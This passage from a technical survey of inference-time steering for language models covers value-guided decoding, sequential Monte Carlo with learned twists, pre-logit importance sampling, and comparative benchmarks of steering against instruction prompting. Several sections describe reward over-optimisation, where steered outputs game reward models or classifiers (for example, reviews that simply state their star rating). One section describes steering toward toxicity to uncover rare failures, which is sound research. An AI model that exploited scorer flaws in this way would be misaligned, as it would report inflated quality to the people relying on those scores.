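The standard errors are about 0.02, so only the difference on PKU-SafeRLHF is well beyond chance. For that result, the researchers allowed the filter to change up to 85% of the safe replies, so it was not very selective. They ran Controlled Decoding at a strength of 0.2, the weakest setting in the study. At that strength, its formula raises the probability of a certainly safe token relative to a certainly unsafe one by a factor of only 1.22. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about which method is better at full strength. The study's trade-off curves are stronger evidence for the filter because they cover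 a range of settings for each method.

### Merge and Guide: several objectives at once

A user may want a reply to be factual, relevant and complete, but how much each quality matters can change from one request to the next. In *Merge and Guide*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) represent these preferences as weights $\mu_i$ on separate rewards $r_i$ and aim to maximise $\sum_i \mu_i r_i$ without new training. They object that RAD needs nearly $k$ times as much computation as ordinary generation. This objection is fair when the reward model is about as large as the base model, but not for the small reward model RAD uses.

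The method works in two stages. The first builds a base model for the request by taking a weighted average of the parameters of several fine-tuned models. Each of these was trained on a mixture of the rewards, because models trained on a single reward combine less well. The second stage averages the parameters of one value model per objective and uses the result to steer the new base model, so only one value model has to run instead of one for each objective.

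Averaging the parameters of neural networks differs from averaging their predictions, and can produce a model worse than any of the originals. Xie and colleagues report that parameter averaging works for their value models, and that the full method follows the requested weights better than earlier methods do. The method is no longer purely plug-in, because the base model changes with every request. Xie and colleagues change the base model because some base models respond to a given guide much better than others.

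### When the score rises and the text gets worse

Even an exact value function only predicts the reward, and the reward can be wrong. Mudgal and colleagues' reward model gave the higher score to the reply that people had rejected in about 20% of its training pairs and nearly 30% of new pairs. Strong steering, like best-of-N with a large $N$, favours texts whose scores are too high, and researchers call the result *over-optimisation*.

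When Mudgal and colleagues steered for helpfulness and harmlessness, replies also got longer. They then subtracted a length score during decoding, which kept the length steady, but the replies won fewer comparisons against the base model's. Some of the earlier wins may have come from length alone, though a second requirement also leaves fewer good candidates to choose from. A language model judged the comparisons, so the experiment does not show which replies people would have preferred.

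In the translation experiment, Meng and colleagues noticed that NADO tended to remove words such as "uh" and "gonna". Removing these signs of informal speech does not necessarily make a translation formal. Meng and colleagues warn that the classifier may rely on superficial features and that NADO then steers the output toward them. Because the reference translations were formal rewrites, dropping filler words could also account for part of the gain in BLEU.

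Steering very hard with RAD lowers toxicity but damages the text. At a strength of 500 on the largest LLaMA, average maximum toxicity fell to 0.133, but perplexity nearly tripled, from 10.4 to 28.6, and diversity fell from 0.80 to 0.70. The toxicity score does not reflect this damage, because dull or broken text is rarely toxic.

The simplest remedy is to limit how far the text may move from the base model. Mudgal and colleagues considered only KL divergences below 10 nats, because earlier studies had found clear signs of over-optimisation beyond that. The limit is generous, because a filter would have to keep only one in 22,000 of the base model's texts to reach it. Subtracting a score for a side effect, as with length, works only if someone has noticed the side effect.

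Evaluating steered replies with a different measure from the one used for steering can reveal over-optimisation, but an independent measure of safety is hard to find. In Einbinder and colleagues' study, the same Llama 3.1 model labelled the training replies as safe or unsafe and then judged the steered ones, so any mistake it makes consistently would count as a success. Their filter reduces the pressure towards such mistakes, because a score above the threshold gives a token no further advantage. But it still lets through harmful replies that the model mislabels as safe.

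## Sampling with weighted candidates: sequential Monte Carlo, from 2023

A value function steers a single text, and a wrong estimate at one token affects the finished text and is never corrected. *Sequential Monte Carlo* (SMC) generates several texts in parallel and tracks how far the sampling has departed from the target, so it can correct for the difference.

### Importance weights

Suppose a program can draw texts from some distribution $q$, the *proposal*, but wants texts from the target. It gives each text an *importance weight*:

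$$w(x) = \frac{p(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}}{q(x)}$$

The more rarely the proposal generates a text relative to the target distribution, the larger that text's weight. If the program draws many texts and picks one with probability proportional to its weight, the result approximately follows the target distribution. The average weight is an unbiased estimate of $Z$. If the proposal is the base model, the weight is $e^{r(x)/\beta}$ and the procedure is soft best-of-n sampling.

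Weights can correct the error from choosing each token greedily, as in the earlier example where local banning starts too many texts with A. A text's weight is the product of the shares of probability left after the ban at each token. The ban removes nine tenths of the probability after A and one tenth after B, so texts that start with A get a weight of 0.1 and texts that start with B get 0.9, which restores the correct proportions.

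Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) demonstrate the error in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*. They asked LLaMA to continue "The Fed says" without using any word of more than five letters. Local banning produced "mortg" and "infl", the beginnings of words that the model could no longer finish. SMC produced "it will buy $100B in debt per month". A search for the single most probable continuation also failed, returning only "no". LLaMA writes that answer only about once in 125,000 tries, but every particular long continuation is even less likely.

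### One round with four candidates

Plain importance sampling computes the weights only after every text is complete, so it wastes effort on texts that went wrong early. SMC repeats three steps at each token:

1. The program extends every partial text by one token.
2. It weights each text by how much the new token changed its prospects.
3. It draws a new set of texts in proportion to the weights. This *resampling* copies promising texts and drops poor ones.

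Let $\psi$ be any positive estimate of a prefix's prospects. The weight in the second step is

$$w_t = \frac{p(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{q(x_t \mid x_{<t})}\cdot\frac{\psi(x_{\le t})}{\psi(x_{<t})}$$

Suppose the prompt is "The film was", the base model proposes the tokens, and $\psi$ estimates the chance of a positive ending. If $\psi$ is set to 1 for the prompt alone, each candidate's weight after its first token equals the $\psi$ estimate for that candidate.

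| Candidate | Weight | Share of total | Expected copies | Copies in one possible draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The film was superb | 0.90 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 2 |
| The film was not | 0.50 | 0.28 | 1.1 | 1 |
| The film was long | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.7 | 1 |
| The film was dull | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.2 | 0 |

In the next round, one copy of "superb" might continue with "and" and the other with "until", while the other texts become "not bad" and "long but". If the new estimates are 0.90, 0.45, 0.80 and 0.60, dividing each by the text's old estimate gives weights of 1.0, 0.5, 1.6 and 2.0. "The film was long but" gets the largest weight, although "superb and" is more likely to end well. "Superb" already received an extra copy for its high estimate, and the division keeps the same word from being counted twice.

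At the last token, the real factor $e^{r(x)/\beta}$ replaces the estimate. The earlier estimates then cancel, so bad estimates make the sampler inefficient, but its output still approaches the target as the number of candidates grows. FUDGE and Controlled Decoding do not make this correction.

### When all survivors share an ancestor

Resampling also reduces variety. Even if four candidates have equal weights, each has a 32% chance of being dropped when they are resampled. With resampling after every token, it takes about six tokens on average until all four texts descend from the same candidate. If that candidate was "The film was superb", no later step can bring back "not bad". The four finished texts also share their opening, so a user learns much less about the target distribution from them than from four independent texts.

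One remedy is to resample only when the weights are very uneven. A common measure of this is the *effective sample size*, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, which is 2.8 for the weights in the table. With a threshold of 2, the program would have kept all four candidates and carried their weights forward. Lew and colleagues instead make several copies of each candidate before extending it, then select from this larger pool without replacement. The copies reuse stored computations for the text they share, which keeps the amount of computation close to that of beam search, a standard method that also tracks several partial texts.

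### Constraints written as programs

Lew and colleagues built a programming library, LLaMPPL, in which a user writes a short program that says how to extend a text and which conditions it must meet. The library then runs SMC. One example looks for a sentence that is likely after each of two different prompts. Using both prompts to propose tokens worked better than using one prompt for proposals and the other only for weights. The examples were demonstrations, and none tested sentiment, topic or toxicity.

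*Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Loula, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to checks that run at very different speeds. A grammar check is fast enough to apply to every possible next token, so it shapes the proposal. Running unfinished code on a test case is too slow for that, so it only affects the weights of existing candidates.

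They tested this on data-science code, database queries, inferring goals and designing molecules. Small open models with SMC outperformed models more than eight times as large, and SMC needed five to ten times fewer candidates than methods that apply the constraints only at the end. Correcting for greedy choices, adding the slow checks and resampling each improved the results. The best-performing methods were also closer to the target distribution in KL divergence. This is better evidence for accurate sampling than the restaurant experiment with gradient samplers, where the methods had different targets. Unlike sentiment, though, code has a correct answer. *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) applies the group's software, GenLM Control, to grammar constraints with small models.

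### Learned twist functions

A program can check grammar as the text grows, but a sentiment score usually exists only for the finished text. In *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024), Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues therefore trained networks to supply the estimates $\psi$, which they call *twist functions*. The best twist equals $e^{V/\beta}$, where $V$ is the exact value function, up to a constant factor for each position that cancels when the program resamples.

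Their method, *contrastive twist learning*, makes the distribution of prefixes implied by the twists match the target's at every length. It changes the network's parameters in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}_{p^*}\left[\nabla \log \psi(x_{\le t})\right] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\nabla \log \psi(x_{\le t})\right]$$

where $\pi$ is the base model's distribution over prefixes multiplied by the current twists. The update raises $\psi$ on prefixes of target texts and lowers it on prefixes that the current twists favour. If the two distributions agree, the terms cancel and learning stops. Target texts are rarely available, so the researchers approximate them by running the sampler and weighting its finished texts by the real score.

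Once trained, the twists can also be used to sample the tokens, with $q(v \mid x_{<t}) \propto p(v \mid x_{<t})\,\psi(x_{<t}, v)$. This is FUDGE's rule with importance weights added. Learning the twists requires training a network for each target. *Sampling for Quality* (2026) avoids this by running SMC with a reward and no learned twists.

### Bounding the distance from the target

Zhao and colleagues directly measure how far a sampler is from its target by bounding $\log Z$ from both sides. Classifier scores don't show this distance, because a program that always printed the same strongly negative review would score perfectly on negative sentiment, although the target contains many other reviews.

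Multiplying the average weights from all rounds gives an estimate $\hat Z$ of $Z$. After the two rounds above, the product is $0.45 \times 1.275 \approx 0.57$. At the end of a run, $\hat Z$ is correct on average, but its logarithm is too low on average because the estimate is noisy. The mean of $\log \hat Z$ over many runs is therefore a lower bound on $\log Z$.

For an upper bound, the program needs one text that certainly comes from the target. It repeats the algorithm with this text among the candidates and guarantees that it survives every resampling step. The mean of $\log \hat Z$ is then too high. If $q$ is the distribution of texts that the sampler returns,

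$$D(q \,\|\, p^*) + D(p^* \,\|\, q) \;\le\; \text{upper bound} - \text{lower bound}$$

To see how the bounds tighten, suppose half of a model's texts score 0.9 and half score 0.1. Suppose also that each text's weight is its score and that the program picks among its candidates only at the end.

| Candidates | Lower bound | True $\log Z$ | Upper bound | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.20 | −0.69 | −0.33 | 0.88 |
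| 2 | −0.95 | −0.69 | −0.51 | 0.44 |

With a single candidate, the output is an unsteered text. Adding a second candidate halves the gap, so the sum of the divergences between the output and the target in both directions is at most 0.44 nats. A good estimate of $\log Z$ also lets one compute each divergence separately for any model whose texts have computable probabilities under that model, including fine-tuned models.

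The upper bound is hard to obtain for rare attributes, because exact texts usually come from drawing texts from the base model and rejecting most of them. Rejection still works, though slowly, when the classifier's probability is raised to a power above 1, because the result is still at most 1. Zhao and colleagues treat exact texts as unavailable in this case, but Kim, Nam and Lee (2025), in *Improving Constrained Generation in Language Models via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, used rejection with an exponent of 10 and kept about one text in 1,700.

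### Reviews with a chosen star rating

For sentiment, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-2 Medium write ten tokens after the prompt "I bought this". The target distribution multiplied each text's base probability by the probability that a classifier trained on Amazon reviews gave to a one-star rating. The twist function was a three-layer network that read the frozen model's hidden states.

They compared four ways of training twists with PPO and DPG, which train a proposal directly. DPG is closely related to Khalifa and colleagues' training procedure. To keep the comparison fair, PPO and DPG also trained only a correction to the frozen model. The divergences are averages over five training runs, with 2,000 texts from each method and 2,000 exact target texts.

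| Method | What the training does | $D(q \,\|\, p^*)$ | $D(p^* \,\|\, q)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | Matches the target's prefixes | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| DPG | Imitates weighted samples | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| SIXO | Separates target prefixes from base-model prefixes | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| Soft Q-learning | Makes each estimate agree with those for the next tokens | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| FUDGE | Predicts the final label from a prefix | 1.01 | 0.77 |
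| PPO | Maximises reward minus a KL penalty | 1.04 | 0.87 |

Contrastive learning came closest in both directions. PPO's results varied widely between runs, with a margin of error of 0.31 in the first column. These figures describe single texts drawn token by token, without weights or resampling, so they compare ways of learning to steer and don't measure what SMC adds. The comparison also has no row for the unsteered model, so it is hard to judge how much steering reduced the distance.

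Contrastive learning seems to have an advantage because it is less affected by approximate training texts. In a separate comparison, the researchers trained on exact target texts instead. DPG improved from 0.89 to 0.70 in the first direction and SIXO from 0.86 to 0.68, while contrastive learning stayed at about 0.70, roughly the same as the other two.

They also printed one example for each star rating, generated with 500 candidates and an exponent of 100 on the classifier's probability. The one-star text ends "It was terrible!", but the three-star text contains "I'm giving 3 stars" and the four-star text also states its rating. Stating the rating is an easy way to get a high score from the classifier, but a user who wanted a mildly positive tone might not accept it.

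This is thin evidence for sentiment control because the divergences cover one prompt, one rating and ten-token texts from a 2019 model, and the researchers used neither human judges nor a second classifier. The experiments by Lew, Loula, Zhao and their colleagues do not include topic control.

### Toxicity as a test of rare targets

Zhao and colleagues used toxicity to test whether SMC can find texts that a model almost never writes, which could help developers uncover rare failures. Weighted draws from their base model, a small model of children's stories, generally included no text that met a strict toxicity threshold. SMC with learned twists eventually reached tight bounds, and it needed far fewer candidates when it also used the twists to choose tokens. Resampling then had no effect on how tight the bounds were, because good twists had made copying and dropping candidates unnecessary,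 at least for texts of ten tokens.

Learning good twists is hard when the target is rare, because the training runs contain few successes. Kim, Nam and Lee therefore fine-tuned the base model on the sampler's own output and trained new twists for it, while keeping the original target. One round reduced the divergence of the proposal from 7.97 to 7.03 nats, but a second lowered it only to 7.02. The method also no longer keeps the base model frozen.

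Two 2026 studies apply SMC to diffusion language models, where the candidates are partly denoised texts instead of prefixes. In *Discrete Diffusion Inference-Time Control with Nested Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026), SMC reached the requested toxicity much more often than best-of-N. *Contrastive Distribution Matching for Amortized Sequential Monte Carlo in Discrete Diffusion* (2026) reports that its learned version of SMC outperformed both best-of-N and ordinary SMC with the same computation, including when scored by a classifier that had not guided the sampling.

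All these experiments steer *toward* toxicity. Reversing the score would give a detoxification method, but these results don't establish that it would work. Most ordinary output is already harmless, so the non-toxic target is close to the base model and SMC has less room to improve on it.

### Noise in the last hidden layer

Kanai, Yoshida and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space*, apply importance weights to random noise instead of tokens. Their method, AISP, changes the *pre-logits*, the hidden vector from which the model computes its logits:

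1. The program adds random noise to the pre-logits at every position and always picks the most probable token. It writes 32 complete replies this way, each with different noise.
2. A reward model scores the replies.
3. The program averages the 32 noise patterns, giving more weight to those with better scores, and centres the next round's noise on this average.

After 32 rounds, it returns the highest-scoring of all 1,024 replies. If $v^i$ is the noise behind reply $i$, $u$ the current centre and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the noise, the weights are

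$$w^i \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{r^i}{\beta} - \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_t u_t \cdot v^i_t\right)$$

The second term corrects for drawing noise around $u$ instead of zero and keeps the search from drifting too far from the base model. In practice, AISP weakens this correction. Unlike TIDE's search over prompt embeddings, AISP needs access to the model's last layer. It returns the best reply it has found, so it doesn't sample from the target distribution either. With a single round and $\beta$ close to zero, it reduces to best-of-N with noisy drafts.

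Kanai and colleagues tested AISP on helpfulness and harmlessness, using three base models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, two reward models and two collections of prompts. AISP beat ordinary best-of-1,024 on average reward in all 12 combinations. With Llama 3 and the UltraRM reward model on Stanford's SHP prompts, the average rose from −2.38 to −1.39. The paper describes its largest gain as about 40%, but the reward's zero point is arbitrary, so only the difference of 0.99 is meaningful.

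A reward difference is usually taken as the log-odds that a person prefers one reply to the other. On that reading, a difference of 0.99 means people would prefer AISP's reply about 73% of the time. With GPT-4 as judge, AISP's reply won in 51% of pairs and best-of-N's in 42%, or 55% to 45% without the draws. On the other collection, HH-RLHF, AISP won more often than it lost in only three of six combinations. So some of the extra reward probably came from replies that the reward model overrates.

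## Testing the methods on equal terms, 2026

Most comparisons so far come from researchers testing their own methods, with prompts and a judge they had picked, so the scores can't be compared directly. Lorandi and Belz (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*, give the example of three papers that measured control of positive and negative sentiment. One team used passages from books and a judge trained on SST-2, another used PPLM's prompts and a judge trained on IMDB, and a third used web text and a different SST-2 judge. The base models also range from the medium-sized GPT-2 for PPLM to the largest GPT-2 for GeDi.

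The choice of prompts alone can reverse a ranking. *PG-CE* (2025) compares DExperts and GeDi on the same model, GPT-2 Large. With non-toxic prompts, DExperts produced at least one toxic continuation for 10.0% of prompts, and GeDi for 24.8%. With toxic prompts, GeDi did better, at 34.2% against 42.2% for DExperts.

Newer steering methods are also difficult to compare directly, because each has its own requirements. Developers often combine several methods, so it is hard to tell which of them produced an effect. *AI Steerability 360* (2026) describes a toolkit that runs different methods through one interface.

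### Twelve systems on 7,231 prompts

Lorandi and Belz searched an archive of computational linguistics papers in September 2023 and found 44 that presented a way to control sentiment, topic or keywords. Only ten came with both public code and a trained model. The final selection has 12 systems, including two general language models prompted with an instruction, Falcon 40B Instruct and Llama 2 70B Chat.

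Two of the systems, Prior CTG and DisCup, are new here. Both train vectors that go in front of the prompt and steer GPT-2 toward an attribute, and DisCup uses a classifier to help train them. Most of the computation for both methods happens before generation starts, so neither is a plug-in score in the way GeDi and PPLM are.

Every system continued the same prompts with three random seeds. The prompts were PPLM's 35 short openings, 5,000 neutral openings from web pages, 1,571 from short stories and 625 captions. For sentiment, each system generated one positive and one negative text per prompt and seed, or about 43,000 texts per system. Three classifiers classified every text, and the table gives the average share of texts classified as having the requested attribute. The web prompts make up 69% of all prompts, so the averages mostly reflect results on those prompts.

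| System | Sentiment (%) | Topic (%) | Seconds per text, sentiment | Seconds per text, topic | Length limit (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior CTG | 92.6 | 84.3 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 50 |
| DisCup | 91.5 | – | 0.50 | – | 20 |
| GeDi | 91.2 | 84.0 | 2.84 | 3.15 | 100 |
| Llama 2 70B, plain instruction | 90.7 | 55.6 | 1.91 | 1.92 | 100 |
| Llama 2 70B, with two examples | 82.1 | 51.1 | 2.41 | 2.41 | 100 |
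| Falcon 40B, plain instruction | 79.8 | 45.9 | 1.37 | 1.35 | 100 |
| PPLM | 73.8 | 72.1 | 37.42 | 11.71 | 50 |
| Falcon 40B, with two examples | 65.8 | 39.0 | 3.20 | 2.91 | 100 |
| BOLT | 63.6 | – | 22.80 | – | 50 |
| CAT-PAW | 61.1 | 62.0 | 14.69 | 12.09 | 50 |
| DExperts | 50.4 | – | 0.19 | – | 20 |
| CTRL | – | 40.6 | – | 1.93 | 256 |

Guessing would score 50% on sentiment and 25% on topic. The four topics were world news, sports, business, and science and technology. PPLM took about 100 times as long per text as Prior CTG.

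The length limits differed, though, which affects the times. GeDi took almost six times as long as DisCup, but it could write five times as many tokens, so the time per token is about the same. Llama 2 and Falcon also ran on different hardware from the rest. Llama 2 needs 138 gigabytes of memory, compared with 9 for GeDi and 7 for Prior CTG.

PPLM's and CAT-PAW's topic scores aren't comparable with the other systems' scores. Neither system had a word list for world news, sports or business, so Lorandi and Belz tested both only on science and technology, which was the easiest topic for every system.

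### A different judge, a different winner

The top three methods on sentiment are within 1.4 points of each other, and their order depends on the judge. GeDi scored 95.0% and 97.6% with two judges trained on SST-2, but 81.0% with the third, which was trained on Yelp reviews. Prior CTG scored between 92.3% and 92.8% with all three. Without the third judge, GeDi would lead by more than three points. It also leads, with 97.4%, if a majority vote of the judges on each text replaces the average of their scores.

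The third classifier deserves less trust. When Lorandi and Belz tested the classifiers on labelled Yelp reviews, this one missed 27% of the positive reviews, although it had been trained on Yelp. GeDi lost most of its points on text meant to be positive, and some of that text may in fact have been positive. The third classifier also comes from the Prior CTG paper.

Fluency depends on the measure too. Lorandi and Belz compared perplexity with the *syntactic log-odds ratio* (SLOR), which corrects for rare words:

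$$\text{SLOR}(x) = \frac{1}{T}\left(\log p(x) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log u(x_t)\right)$$

Here $u(x_t)$ is the probability of a token without any context, and a higher SLOR is better. Suppose "cat" has a probability of 1 in 1,000 on its own and 1 in 100 in its sentence, so it adds $\log 10 \approx 2.3$ to the sum. If "okapi" has a probability of 1 in a million on its own and 1 in 100,000 in its sentence, it adds the same amount but raises perplexity far more.

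In the sentiment test, Falcon with a plain instruction came tenth of eleven on perplexity and fourth on SLOR. Across all systems, the correlation between the two measures was −0.07, when it should be strongly negative. Lorandi and Belz attribute this to perplexity's bias against unusual but fluent text.

A simpler explanation for most of the disagreement between perplexity and SLOR may be a few texts with extremely high perplexity. Falcon's average perplexity was 1,911, and 99 texts at 20 and one at 190,000 would average about 1,920. SLOR uses logarithms, so that one text would lower the average SLOR by only about 0.09. Without Falcon and Llama 2, the correlation between the two measures is −0.98. For the seven remaining systems, SLOR plus the logarithm of perplexity is between 15.5 and 16.3, so the correction for rare words hardly differs between them. Averaging the logarithm of perplexity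 might have fixed the ranking without a new measure.

### Two attributes in the same text

Papers on controlling several attributes usually average the separate scores. A user who asks for a cheerful text about sport wants one text that is both, so Lorandi and Belz also counted the texts that had both the requested sentiment and the requested topic.

| System | Sentiment (%) | Topic (%) | Average (%) | Both (%) |
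|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior CTG | 85.5 | 64.9 | 75.2 | 53.9 |
| PPLM | 59.7 | 86.6 | 73.2 | 51.9 |
| Llama 2 70B, plain instruction | 87.6 | 55.7 | 71.6 | 48.4 |
| Falcon 40B, plain instruction | 67.9 | 40.7 | 54.3 | 29.3 |
| Multi CTG | 50.1 | 24.9 | 37.5 | 12.5 |

The joint score is close to the product of the two single scores, as it would be if success on one attribute were independent of success on the other. For Prior CTG, the product is 0.855 × 0.649, or 55.5%. An average of 75% can therefore mean that almost half the texts miss at least one attribute.

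According to the paper's text, PPLM has the best joint score, but in its table Prior CTG does. Either way, PPLM's 51.9% is not comparable with the other scores, because PPLM was again tested only on science and technology.

Multi CTG, a system that trains a separate set of vectors for each attribute, scored almost exactly at chance (one half, one quarter and one eighth). A weak method's scores would normally differ slightly from chance, so it seems more likely that the request never reached the model.

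Keyword results also depend on the measure. When asked to include four given words, BOLT included at least one in 99.0% of texts but all four in only 26.7%. The first figure agrees with BOLT's published result, which came from a lenient test that required only one of the words.

### Eight scores against the originals

For six systems, Lorandi and Belz could set their results beside the original paper's on what they list as the same prompts.

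| System and attribute | Original (%) | Retest (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Prior CTG, sentiment | 99.7 | 91.6 |
| Prior CTG, topic | 97.8 | 89.7 |
| DExperts, sentiment | 95.4 | 50.5 |
| DisCup, sentiment | 94.3 | 92.2 |
| BOLT, sentiment | 80.1 | 64.9 |
| PPLM, sentiment | 78.8 | 82.2 |
| CAT-PAW, sentiment | 52.1 | 65.2 |
| CAT-PAW, topic | 49.1 | 76.5 |

Five of the eight scores fell. The correlation between the two columns is 0.31, which is not statistically significant. Lorandi and Belz conclude that published claims may substantially misrepresent what the systems can do.

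Much of that weak correlation comes from DExperts, which was probably retested with its steering turned off by mistake. The appendix lists its control strength as $\alpha = 0.0$, a setting at which the two experts have no effect on GPT-2's output. The scores of about 50% from all three judges fit this explanation. The DExperts paper used 3.2 for sentiment, and *Don't Let It Fade* (2025) reports the same setting for its expert-model baseline.

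The DExperts row is better read as the plain GPT-2 baseline that the study otherwise lacks. The zero could be a misprint, but that wouldn't explain why DExperts scored at chance. The appendix does seem to contain at least one other misprint. It lists three updates per token for PPLM on sentiment and ten on topics, the reverse of the original settings, but the running times of 37 seconds for sentiment and 12 for topics fit the original ones.

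Without DExperts, the correlation between the old and new scores rises to 0.74. With seven pairs, that is still just short of the usual threshold for significance (p ≈ 0.06). The published scores may rank the systems better than the correlation with DExperts included suggests, though they are still too high for Prior CTG and BOLT.

Two of the scores that rose, PPLM's and CAT-PAW's, are also hard to interpret. The retest put the name of the attribute, such as "positive", before PPLM's prompt, which may have raised its score. PPLM also generated only one draft in the retest, whereas its original score came from the best of ten. CAT-PAW's original sentiment score seems to come from its test with two gloomy prompts, which make positive text harder to generate than PPLM's neutral prompts do.

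The tests also treated the systems equally by running each at the one setting its own paper recommended. GeDi ran at a control strength of 30, which increases control but reduces fluency considerably, while other systems ran at milder settings. Plotting a curve of control against fluency for each system would have been fairer but would have required many more runs.

### Plain instructions as a rival

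In Lorandi and Belz's sentiment tests, Llama 2 with a one-sentence instruction came within two points of the best system and beat PPLM, BOLT and CAT-PAW by 17 points or more. These results don't support their conclusion that specialised systems outperform general language models consistently.

The specialised systems led on topics, 84% to 56%, but the test favoured them. All three topic judges were trained on AG News, the same collection GeDi's guide was trained on. In AG News, "World" means international news, but Llama 2 received only a request for a text with a "World" topic, with no explanation of the label.

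The examples in the longer prompts didn't help either, and lowered Llama 2's sentiment score by almost nine points and Falcon's by 14. For the web prompts, the "positive" example was a sentence about the cooling of the moon's interior, and the "negative" one described the size of a sail that a company planned to fly. Both are neutral, so a model that learned from them would write neutral text.

An earlier study with human judges, *Controllable Text Generation in the Instruction-Tuning Era* (Ashok and Póczos, 2024), reached the opposite conclusion. It compared steering with instructions on models with 7 billion parameters. The study used 50 prompts for toxicity and sentiment and 20 for topic, and three people rated each text from 1 to 10. The table gives results for Mistral 7B Instruct. NeuroLogic, a later version of the keyword method, finishes the text greedily after each candidate token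 and scores the result.

| Method | Non-toxic | Positive | World news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 7.86 | 8.11 | 7.89 |
| Instruction with two examples | 7.72 | 7.69 | 7.72 |
| FUDGE | 7.35 | 7.49 | 7.14 |
| NeuroLogic | 7.48 | 7.53 | 7.21 |
| Several drafts, best by classifier | 6.56 | 7.67 | 7.16 |
| DExperts | 7.22 | 7.39 | 7.20 |
| One human writer | 7.92 | 8.04 | 7.84 |

(DExperts' first two scores are for the version of Mistral without instruction training.)

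Plain instructions did better than the other automatic methods on all three attributes, and about as well as the human writer, who was the study's first author. The topic was world news, the category where Llama 2 did badly in the 2026 comparison, but in this study the instruction named the topic clearly and people judged the results.

The gaps are not much larger than the standard deviations that Ashok and Póczos report, so a single column of results would be weak evidence. But instructions also ranked first on toxicity and sentiment for two other model families, Falcon and MPT. For those two, steering was tested only on the versions without instruction training, which makes the comparison less even.

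Ashok and Póczos also point out that many steering classifiers are trained on film reviews but then used to score news or chat. Steering with an instruction avoids this mismatch.

Both studies tested models from 2023, and the 2026 comparison did not measure toxicity or use human judges. Evidence from newer models is still narrow. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that tests of prompting and of steering through a model's internal activations often cover only a few behaviours, such as sentiment, safety and personas, and that systematic control of a model remains an open question.

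### How positive is 0.6?

Getting a specific degree of positivity from a model is harder than getting positive text. In *SENSESHIFT*, Masoudian, Frohmann and colleagues (2026) had models replace one sentence in a story with one at a given sentiment level between −1 and 1. VADER, a rule-based scorer, rated the new sentences. The last column shows how often the new sentence at least fell in the right category (negative, neutral or positive).

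| Method | Average error | Correlation with request | Right category (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction | 0.48 | 0.34 | 44 |
| GPT-4o-mini, instruction | 0.44 | 0.53 | 54 |
| Qwen3 32B, instruction | 0.32 | 0.76 | 65 |
| OSS-120B, instruction | 0.30 | 0.79 | 66 |
| Gemma 2 2B, steered activations | 0.56 | 0.18 | 39 |
| Gemma 2 2B, trained on sentiment levels | 0.21 | 0.74 | 75 |
| SenseShift, 0.4B | 0.20 | 0.79 | 78 |

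SenseShift is a small model that fills in blanked-out sentences. It was trained on stories in which a token before each sentence marks its sentiment level. The largest instructed model, with 120 billion parameters, matched SenseShift's correlation with the requested levels, but its average error was 50% larger, and a third of its sentences fell in the wrong category.

VADER, which scored the outputs, had also labelled the training stories, so SenseShift was trained on VADER's scale while the instructed models were not. An instructed model's text could reasonably match a sentiment of 0.6 and still get a different score from VADER. The high correlation of OSS-120B fits this explanation. People judged only the two trained models and saw little difference between them, preferring SenseShift's sentiment in 31% of cases and Gemma's in 28%.

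The advantage also depended on the training data. A SenseShift model trained on Yelp reviews got the category right for 61% of stories, fewer than OSS-120B did. The one trained on stories got it right for 85% of reviews, compared with 69% for the model trained on reviews. Masoudian and colleagues add that stronger models than those they could test might narrow the gap.

### When a separate score still helps

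None of this shows that a plug-in score would hit a target of 0.6 more reliably than an instruction. Methods such as DExperts let the user set the steering strength, but the same strength gives different results on different prompts. A score for the finished text is more useful here. A program could ask an instructed model for ten sentences and keep the one whose score is nearest to 0.6. C3TG's revisions, which came closer to requested intensities than prompting did, work on a similar principle. Masoudian and colleagues did not test the ten-sentence method, which would be the natural comparison for their trained model.

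Steering token by token also requires access to the model's logits. A developer who gets only text back from a commercial service can write instructions and choose among drafts, but can't run GeDi or DExperts on that model. With an open model, the developer can combine instructions and steering. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of decoding methods, describes one method that does this, ROSE. It works like classifier-free guidance but contrasts two opposite prompts and steers away from the bad one, which makes the answer safer.

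Wang and colleagues prefer decoding methods to prompts partly because small changes in wording can alter a prompt's results, as the two bad examples given to Llama 2 illustrate. But decoding methods are also sensitive to small changes if changing one number in a configuration file can take DExperts from 95% to chance.

The case for a separate score is stronger when people can recognise what they want but can't describe it. A reward model can learn the unwritten rule from thousands of choices between replies, and a moderation team's past decisions can be used the same way. The case is weaker when a description is available, because a developer can put it straight into the prompt. Ashok and Póczos propose building a classifier from a description alone. The model to be steered writes texts, a second language model labels them according to the description, and the classifier learns from the labels.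 This removes the mismatch between film reviews and news, but putting the description in the prompt did better in their own tests.

Some requirements never appear in the user's request. Liang and colleagues call these *implicit* conditions and give the example of a customer service system that should always stay polite and positive. A developer can put this in a standing instruction, but the model may still fail to follow it when a customer is rude. Scoring each draft checks the reply itself, whatever the customer wrote.

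Results are mixed for requirements that a program can check by counting. When Ashok and Póczos asked Mistral for continuations of exactly two sentences, an instruction succeeded 92% of the time and NeuroLogic succeeded every time. For exactly five words, the instruction succeeded 12% of the time and NeuroLogic 3%, and neither ever produced exactly two verbs. Checking drafts would help little with the word and verb requirements, because so few texts would pass.
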